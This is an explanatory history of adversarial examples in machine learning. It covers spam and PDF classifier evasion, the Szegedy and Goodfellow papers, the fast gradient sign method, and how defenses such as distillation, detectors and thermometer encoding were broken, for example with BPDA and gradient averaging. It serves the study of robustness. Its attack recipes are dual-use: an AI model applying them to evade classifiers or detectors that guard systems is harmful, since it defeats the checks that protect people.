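# Adversarial examples and the early ties between machine learning and AI safety

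## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model that someone has altered or chosen to make the model get it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a picture of a pig that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91 percent confidence. They add a pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005 so that a person cannot see it, and the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99 percent confidence.

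Two groups reported attacks of this kind on neural networks in 2013. Making models that resist them proved very hard, and by 2020 researchers had published more than 3,000 papers on the subject. The problem also attracted people who were mainly concerned about the harm that far more advanced AI might do, and it gave them a technical subject in common with mainstream machine learning researchers.

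The term "adversarial example" has no settled definition, as Ian Goodfellow, who coined it, acknowledges. At first it meant an ordinary image with a change too small to notice. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a wider definition, which covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. He includes a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a strong vision model tagged only as "material". He also counts attempts that fail, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition. Most research has stayed with the narrower kind, in which the attacker adds a change, called a perturbation, to a normal image. Attacks with adversarial examples happen after training has finished. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies as "poisoning".

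### How a classifier learns, and how the same method breaks it

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. Three collections of labelled pictures recur throughout the research. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), a primer for physicists, likens it to the "Hello World" program that beginners write first. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frog and truck. ImageNet has over 14 million photographs, but most work uses a subset of about 1.2 million in 1,000 categories.

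A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. A neural network combines them using weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the model. Training sets the weights automatically. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had about 60 million of them.

To train a model, one needs a measure of how wrong it is on a given example, and this is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the pig at 91 percent, the loss is about 0.09. If "pig" fell to 1 percent, the loss would be about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way and repeats this over many batches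 of examples:

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of loss(θ, x, y) with respect to θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and η for the size of the step.

The attack also uses the gradient of the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture, looking for a perturbation δ that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to a limit on δ. The gradient with respect to the picture has one entry for every pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The attacker changes each value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, brings any value that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats the process with the gradient at the new picture.

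A simple model shows why tiny changes to an input can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If each weight has size 0.1 and ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels, the total moves by about 9.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 0.2. In real networks, too, random noise seldom changes the answer, while a calculated perturbation often does. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether these networks fail for the same reason.

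### How large a change counts

Without a limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner, and the classifier would be correct to label it an airliner. Researchers therefore cap the perturbation's size with a norm bound, usually written ε, and measure that size in two main ways.

A grey picture has nine pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. If an attacker changes every pixel by 8, the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, is 8. The L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of 9 × 8², or 24. If the attacker instead changes one pixel by 24 and leaves the rest alone, both norms are 24. A max-norm cap of 8 therefore permits only the first change, while an L2 cap of 24 permits both.

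*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defenses, uses the usual caps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the max-norm cap is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an L2 cap of 0.5, which lets an attacker move a single colour value halfway across its range, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a little over two brightness levels each.

Goodfellow argues that the cap is there to preserve the picture's label rather than to keep the change invisible. Scoring a model on an altered picture requires knowing the right answer for that picture, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered picture can keep the original's label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible, so long as the label still holds. Goodfellow also uses MNIST to argue for the max norm. He found a 4 and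 a 9 that were only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, while random noise that left another 4 perfectly readable had moved it by 4.8. An L2 cap loose enough to allow the noise would also allow turning a 4 into a 9. Under the max norm, the noise measured 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

Goodfellow calls the set-up a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) admits that it matches real threats poorly, but argues that a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. That seems right for an attacker who can edit an image file. It is less obvious for someone putting stickers on a road sign, who can make large changes but can't control individual pixels.

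### What the attacker wants and knows

The norm bound is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they want. Any mistake is enough for some attackers, but an intruder trying to get past face recognition needs a specific one, in which the system identifies them as someone with access to the building.

A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights, and so can compute the gradient directly, while a black-box attacker can see only outputs. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" loosely: some let the attacker see the model's probabilities, some only the chosen label, and some allow no queries at all.

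Keeping a model's internals secret protects it less than one might expect, because an input that fools one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to build an adversarial example, and send that example to the real target. In one experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, a fifth network had an accuracy between 0 and 6 percent on images built to fool four others, even though it was not used to build them. Carlini and colleagues therefore want defenders to assume a white-box attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A defense that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box attacks, but a defense tested only against black-box attacks may fail against a white-box one.

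Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the bound. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. In practice, researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still gets right. If a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and an attack makes it misclassify 4,000 of those, clean accuracy is 90 percent and robust accuracy is at most 50 percent, since a better attack may lower the figure. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation within the bound changes the answer, which gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, often well below the true value.

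Adversarial testing differs from the usual random testing because an attacker deliberately searches for failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure.

### The same-source assumption

Random testing was nevertheless the foundation of machine learning, and for good reason. Researchers split a dataset in two, train a model on one part and score it on the other. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for trusting the score: the test data must have played no part in building the model, there must be enough of it, and the examples must be independent draws from one fixed source, the same source as the new cases to which the score is meant to apply. Researchers call the last condition "independent and identically distributed",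 or i.i.d. It is roughly like shuffling one large pile of photographs and dealing it into a training stack and a test stack.

Under those conditions, the average error on the test set is a good estimate of the average error on fresh examples, which gives machine learning an easier and more objective measure of success than most fields have. For example, if a model scores 99 percent on 10,000 test images, its true accuracy is very probably within about 0.2 percentage points of that.

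After decades of funding research that made large promises about machine vision and translation, DARPA, the US defense research agency, began in the late 1980s to insist on shared data and scores on unseen examples. Academic researchers adopted the same practice, which Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces to a public repository of datasets that a graduate student, David Aha, set up in those years. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, applied this method on a large scale. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part, and that the organisers withheld the test labels, so entrants had to send their answers to a server. The contest counted an error when the right label was not among a model's five best guesses for a picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision*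 (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2 percent in 2010, 16.4 percent for AlexNet in 2012, and 3.57 percent in 2015, the first winning rate below the roughly 5 percent of a trained human.

An attacker breaks the assumption in two ways. The altered pictures do not come from the source that produced the training data, and they are not independent draws, because someone who finds one mistake can send the same image repeatedly. A model that is right 99 percent of the time gives no protection against a person who submits only the other 1 percent. Mądry and colleagues think the failure is unsurprising, since standard training lowers the average loss and contains no term for an adversary. In their view, the pig example shows a gap between the goal researchers wrote down and the behaviour they expected it to produce.

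Few people in machine learning had looked for adversarial examples, though security researchers had published on evading classifiers since 2004. Goodfellow recalls that models before about 2013 made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that a contrived one held little interest. For part of that time, even the best system in the world got more than a quarter of normal photographs wrong.

### Two communities around 2013

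By then mainstream machine learning was changing quickly. The AlexNet team presented its result in December 2012, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from 2013. That year Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which was devoted to deep learning. Researchers judged a new idea mainly by whether it beat the best existing score on a benchmark.

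Few people worried about advanced AI, and they worked on something else. Their subject is now called AI safety, a term with a broad and a narrow use. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad use, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including biased decisions and breaches of privacy. They also document that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, to refer to catastrophic risk from future systems. Research on adversarial examples intersects mostly with the work of this second group. Their central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. They worry that a very capable system with somewhat different goals would act on them effectively, and against human interests.

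One of the few organisations working on this was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name in January 2013. It operated on a tiny scale. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) asked donors for up to $230,000, including matching gifts, to help it move from "movement-building" into research. MIRI (2013) records four participants at what it counts as its first research workshop, in November 2012: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google.

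Two of the four people at the workshop worked at Google, so the group had ties to the technology industry, but its work was separate from mainstream machine learning. The workshop dealt with logic, probability and reflection, meaning how a reasoning system can reason soundly about itself. The institute called its field "Friendly AI" and sought mathematical results that would apply to general-purpose systems nobody had yet built. This work needed no datasets or trained networks, and ImageNet scores had no bearing on it. The gap did not narrow right away. According to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 to do more mathematics, as the mainstream was moving to large trained networks.

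## What did the first papers discover?

### Spam filters and PDF files

The earliest research on deliberately fooling a trained classifier dealt with junk email. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that nearly all data-mining methods assumed the data would stay the same whatever the classifier did. But spammers rewrote their messages as soon as a filter began to catch them. Dalvi and colleagues therefore treated spam filtering as a game between two players, each with costs and payoffs, and worked out good moves for both.

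Their filter used naive Bayes, the standard choice for spam at the time. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores can add the lowest-scoring words first and stop once the total falls below the threshold. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

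Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy by checking whether an innocent-looking message could be disguised spam. It missed only 93 of the messages with added words. That result depended on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not know the filter had changed. When the researchers ran the word-adding game for more rounds, it never stabilized. Words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

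Naive Bayes adds up fixed scores, which makes it a linear classifier, like the weighted sum in the previous section. Security researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, a belief was spreading that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so an attacker has no fixed list of scores to exploit. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this belief with a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded half the time against a linear version and 0.025 percent of the time against a nonlinear one.

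Battista Biggio, of the University of Cagliari, suspected that the attack was simply the wrong one for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient of the classifier's score shows which features matter most for a particular file, however complicated the classifier is. Šrndić and Laskov joined the project that tested this, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published the results later in 2013. They wrote the attack as an optimization problem:

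minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious file, x is the altered one, g is the classifier's score (positive for malicious, negative for legitimate), and d measures how much the attacker has changed. The attack lowers g with the same kind of repeated gradient steps as the image attack described earlier, and it continues after the label flips. A defender can easily catch a file that barely passes as legitimate by moving the threshold, so the attacker wants one that passes by a wide margin.

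The PDF detectors counted keywords in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the researchers allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, almost every time. The attack also worked on nonlinear versions, though it took somewhat more keywords. It was only slightly less successful when the attacker could not see the classifier and had to train a substitute on 100 files. To demonstrate the attack visually, the researchers altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it 7.

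Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate files, the search kept moving and the attack evaded the networks far more often. The networks had looked robust because the original attack was weak, and the designers of many defenses later made the same mistake of trusting results from weak attacks.

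### The dispute over priority

Most machine learning researchers learned of the problem from a different paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which Christian Szegedy of Google and six co-authors posted in December 2013. Many later papers treat it as the start of the subject. Biggio and Roli call this the field's main misconception and argue that deep learning researchers spent years rediscovering things that security researchers already knew. Biggio repeated the point in the 2025 conference keynote *Wild Patterns*, which included a slide titled "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

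In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy says that he found the examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years because he was "too lazy to publish". He and his manager had considered a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Then Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author, proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Other contributors withdrew their material, which left mostly adversarial examples. Goodfellow, another co-author, describes the Biggio and Szegedy work as concurrent. The first written record he has of Szegedy's result is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio.

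Security researchers clearly had the general idea of altering an input to evade a classifier first, by about a decade. Biggio's group was also the first to publish a gradient attack on neural networks, months before Szegedy's team, though Szegedy seems to have had his result already. Credit for transfer is harder to assign. Goodfellow gives it to Szegedy's team, while Biggio and Roli point to the substitute-classifier experiment. In that experiment the substitute was the same type of model as the target, whereas Szegedy's team tested transfer between networks of different designs. Their paper also showed, as the security work had not, that the best image classifiers of the day failed after changes that nobody could see.

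Biggio's group wanted to know whether criminals could get past a detector, while Szegedy's wanted to understand what a network had learned. To do so, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify it differently. Biggio and Roli report that Szegedy's group expected the background or the object's shape to change. If a bus had needed feathers and a neck before the network classified it as an ostrich, the method would have revealed which features the network used to recognize ostriches.

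### Buses into ostriches

Szegedy's team posed the search as follows. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r that solves:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The function f returns the network's label, and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the researchers minimized a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting to find a small perturbation that still produced that label. They used L-BFGS for the minimization, a standard routine that needs many gradient calculations for each image.

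The attack altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, including one of a school bus, so that the network labelled them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255. The team stated that they had picked the displayed images at random.

On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Larger random noise still left 51 percent of the digits correctly classified, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

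The team was most surprised that adversarial examples built against one network could also fool another. Training involves a good deal of chance, starting with the random initial values of the weights, so each network might be expected to have its own weak points. To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They built adversarial examples against a network trained on the first half and gave them to a network of the same design trained on the second. It misclassified 5.9 percent of them, compared with 2.4 percent of images with random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size. A network of a different design trained on the first half misclassified 98 percent of the enlarged examples.

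Transfer was weak for the smallest perturbations and strong for somewhat larger ones. This ruled out the idea that adversarial examples were accidents of a single training run. Szegedy's team suggested that the examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Random testing would almost never land in such a pocket. But it was hard to see why two networks trained on different data would have pockets in the same places.

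### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too linear. Many people had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts with a weighted-sum classifier like the one in the previous section. Suppose it has n inputs, its weights have average size m, and a max-norm cap lets each input change by at most ε. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε × m × n. If the direction of each change is random instead, and the weights are equal in size, the output typically moves by only ε × m × √n.

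An ImageNet classifier that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the aligned perturbation moves the output by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random signs move it by about 0.03. The same weight and ε give much smaller effects on smaller pictures:

| Picture | Inputs | Aligned shift | Typical random shift |
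|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.03 |

The max norm of the perturbation is 0.007 in every row. A shift of 10.5 can take the probability of a label from 1 percent to over 99 percent in a classifier that turns its output into a probability in the usual way. The table makes the argument look a little stronger than it is by keeping the average weight fixed. If weights shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, the aligned shift would still grow, but only in proportion to that square root.

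The argument needs another step for deep networks, because they are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers make networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, the most common building block, leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at the edges. If the pieces are large enough, a perturbation that would fool a linear model should fool the network too.

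This suggested a much cheaper attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of loss(θ, x, y) with respect to x)

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each coordinate of the input by ε in the direction of the corresponding sign. This is a single full-sized step of the repeated procedure in the previous section. For a linear classifier with two labels, it gives the most damaging perturbation within a max-norm limit of ε. For a deep network it is an approximation, and how well it works is a rough test of how linear the network is.

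One target of the attack was a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. With an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, the network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People can still read these digits easily, even though an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper. On CIFAR-10, a similar network had an error rate of about 87 percent with an ε of 0.1.

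The image that became the standard illustration of adversarial examples came from an attack on GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with just under 60 percent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added the signs of the gradient to the photograph, scaled by an ε of 0.007, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99 percent confidence. The figure shows the panda, a square of coloured static and a second panda that looks the same as the first. The static is the sign pattern at full strength, since it would be invisible at the strength used in the attack. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for general readers, Goodfellow explains that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. The researchers made it in the more precise numbers that go into the network. An attacker who could only supply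 an ordinary image file would therefore have needed a somewhat larger change.

### How good was the explanation?

The linear account explained why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of the perturbation is what matters, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and any model with similar weights will fail in the same regions. Models that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit steadily along the adversarial direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range, which would not happen if adversarial examples occupied only tiny pockets.

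They also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They built adversarial examples against the maxout network and showed them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs close to stored templates, agreed with the maxout network on 54.3 percent of shared mistakes. The RBF network also failed more sensibly. It got 55.4 percent of adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent. However, RBF networks generalize poorly, and the team could not train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data well.

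Other explanations fit the results poorly. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should have cancelled those quirks, but a group of twelve still misclassified 91.1 percent of the adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise hardly helped either, as the linear account predicts.

These results are good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause in deep networks. For example, when the RBF network and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class more than half the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that even the RBF network behaves partly linearly. It could also mean that all the models had learned the same misleading patterns from the data, an idea that later researchers developed into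 a rival theory.

The fast gradient sign method also made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples. Szegedy's team had already tried this, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples against the current version of the network throughout training. They weighted the losses on the original and altered digits equally. The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, though its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4 percent. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it didn't show whether the network could resist a stronger one. Later versions of adversarial training had to use stronger attacks from the start.

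### Why it mattered outside security

Nobody was surprised that spammers could beat spam filters. Most people who trained image classifiers had no attackers to worry about, but they cared about adversarial examples because these cast doubt on what a good test score meant.

In November 2014 a machine learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the Szegedy paper. The presenter's slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), do not mention attackers. The group was puzzled because the networks did well on new images from the same source, so they were not obviously overfitting. One member observed that a classifier could be wrong on a set of points scattered densely throughout the space and still have an excellent average score. The presenter suggested "be careful what you wish for". Even ten million training images leave large gaps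 in a space with so many dimensions, and ordinary training does not require the network to behave smoothly in them.

The slides also propose trying the attack on a support vector machine. Biggio's group had published that experiment the year before, which suggests that little of the security work had reached researchers elsewhere in machine learning.

Adversarial examples also raised a worry about how networks represent images. Computer vision researchers often used a network's internal features to measure how alike two pictures were, assuming that pictures which look similar to people would have similar features. Two pictures of a panda that no person could tell apart, but that a network put in different classes, were a clear counterexample. In December 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated the opposite failure. They produced images that looked like static or abstract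 patterns to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99 percent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues barely needed to search for such images. When they fed random noise to an MNIST network, it confidently assigned a digit to 98 percent of the samples.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts." It compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with no buildings behind them, because the classifier works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that would rarely occur. This is a stronger claim than the experiments support, since a model could learn a good deal about what pandas look like and still misclassify a photo of one after a carefully calculated pattern is added. But the paper described a failure that the usual tests could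 not detect, in the systems that had just made the field famous.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an opportunity, because researchers can try to fix a flaw they know about. They had some reason for optimism, since adversarial training had also reduced the maxout network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. A larger network averaged 0.78 percent, about the same as the best published result for that version of the task. It looked as though work on adversarial examples might also benefit researchers who cared only about benchmark scores.

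## Why did most defenses fail?

Adversarial training had made one network better at resisting one weak attack, and over the next few years researchers proposed many other defenses. Most had excellent test results. Other researchers then broke them, often within months and often with only small changes to existing attacks.

### Defensive distillation

One of the first defenses that looked like a solution adapted a method for compressing large networks into small ones. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network on labelled images and recorded the probabilities it gave for each image, such as 80 percent for "7" and 20 percent for "1". They then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. They expected small changes to an image to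 have less effect on the second network's output.

The method depends on a setting called temperature. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all labels j)

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained both networks at a high temperature, then set T back to 1 when the second network classified new images. They tested this defense with an attack Papernot had helped design, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. The gradients that attackers use shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

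Those tiny gradients came from the change of temperature. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its raw scores about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Suppose there are only two labels, and the right one normally scores 5 higher, which gives the wrong one a probability of about 0.7 percent. If the gap grows to 500, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually compute with, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, and the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the scaling corrects none of the network's mistakes.

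In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at UC Berkeley, showed that an attacker could undo the scaling. They divided the scores by the temperature before computing the gradient and made two other minor changes to Papernot's attack. The modified attack succeeded against a distilled network on 96.4 percent of MNIST digits, changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86 percent of the time on an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

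A month later they released stronger attacks for general use, one for each of three ways of measuring a perturbation's size. The L2 attack from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest other score − target score, −κ)

The scores are the network's raw scores for the altered picture. The target is the wrong label the attacker wants, and "highest other score" is the best score among the remaining labels. Once the target leads by a margin of κ, the second term stops falling and the search only shrinks the perturbation. The attacker tries several values of c to balance the two terms. Szegedy's team had minimized a similar sum, but with a loss based on probabilities, which leads to the rounding to zero that raw scores avoid.

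The new attacks succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks. Distillation made the attacker's changes somewhat larger. The average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still too small to see. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, the max-norm attack could produce any label the researchers chose by changing pixel values a single brightness level.

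### Ten ways to detect an attack

Since classifying adversarial examples correctly was so hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. Six worked much less well than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could evade all ten. Against this attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

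Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, for example, had retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial". It detected 98.5 percent of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had built against the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10 percent larger. The classifier had learned to recognize examples that one attack had produced against one network, and the retraining had given it new weaknesses.

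The hardest detector to beat used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It ran each image through many of these reduced networks and rejected the image if their outputs varied too much. The detector still caught 60 percent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, and researchers who stopped there could have reported in good faith that the defense worked. Carlini and Wagner realized that their objective was hard to minimize, replaced it with the average loss over many of the reduced networks, and then succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

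Combining several defenses did not help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked groups of detectors and found them not much harder to evade than the individual detectors.

### Hidden gradients

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking. Goodfellow explains that such a defense hides useful gradients from the attacker but doesn't secure the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. The images that fool the model still exist, as close to the originals as before. The attacker can still find them in several other ways, such as building examples against a different model and relying on them to transfer.

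By early 2018 most designers of defenses were testing them against strong attacks that follow the gradient over many steps, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

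Some of these defenses included a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran such a defense normally to get the network's answer, but when they computed the gradient, they replaced that step with a smooth function that resembled it. If the step changed the picture only slightly, they could treat it as though it did nothing. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

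Other defenses made random changes to the picture or the network, so a gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. Attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over many runs. One team had said that an attack covering more of the random choices was computationally "impossible". Averaging cut their defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. The remaining defenses sent the picture through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Attackers could often approximate the chain or rewrite the problem to avoid it.

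### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues including Goodfellow, built on Goodfellow's view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 and 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The team hoped these jumps would break up the network's near-linear behaviour. They combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00 to 79.16 percent.

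In *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, a December talk at a workshop for alignment researchers, Goodfellow (2017) presented thermometer codes as one of two promising recent techniques. He said the CIFAR-10 result would have been the best in the world on unaltered images six years earlier, but he also warned of "a long road ahead".

Athalye and colleagues broke the defense about two months later. Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 flips a digit. The code's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Buckman's team had built a special attack for these codes, but it was fairly weak. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which replaced each jump with a gradual ramp to compute the slope. Accuracy fell from 80 to 30 percent under a max-norm cap of 0.031 (about 8/255).

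In the same study, an adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47 percent accuracy. The encoding had made the network less robust because training had used the weaker attack. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1 percent at half that cap.

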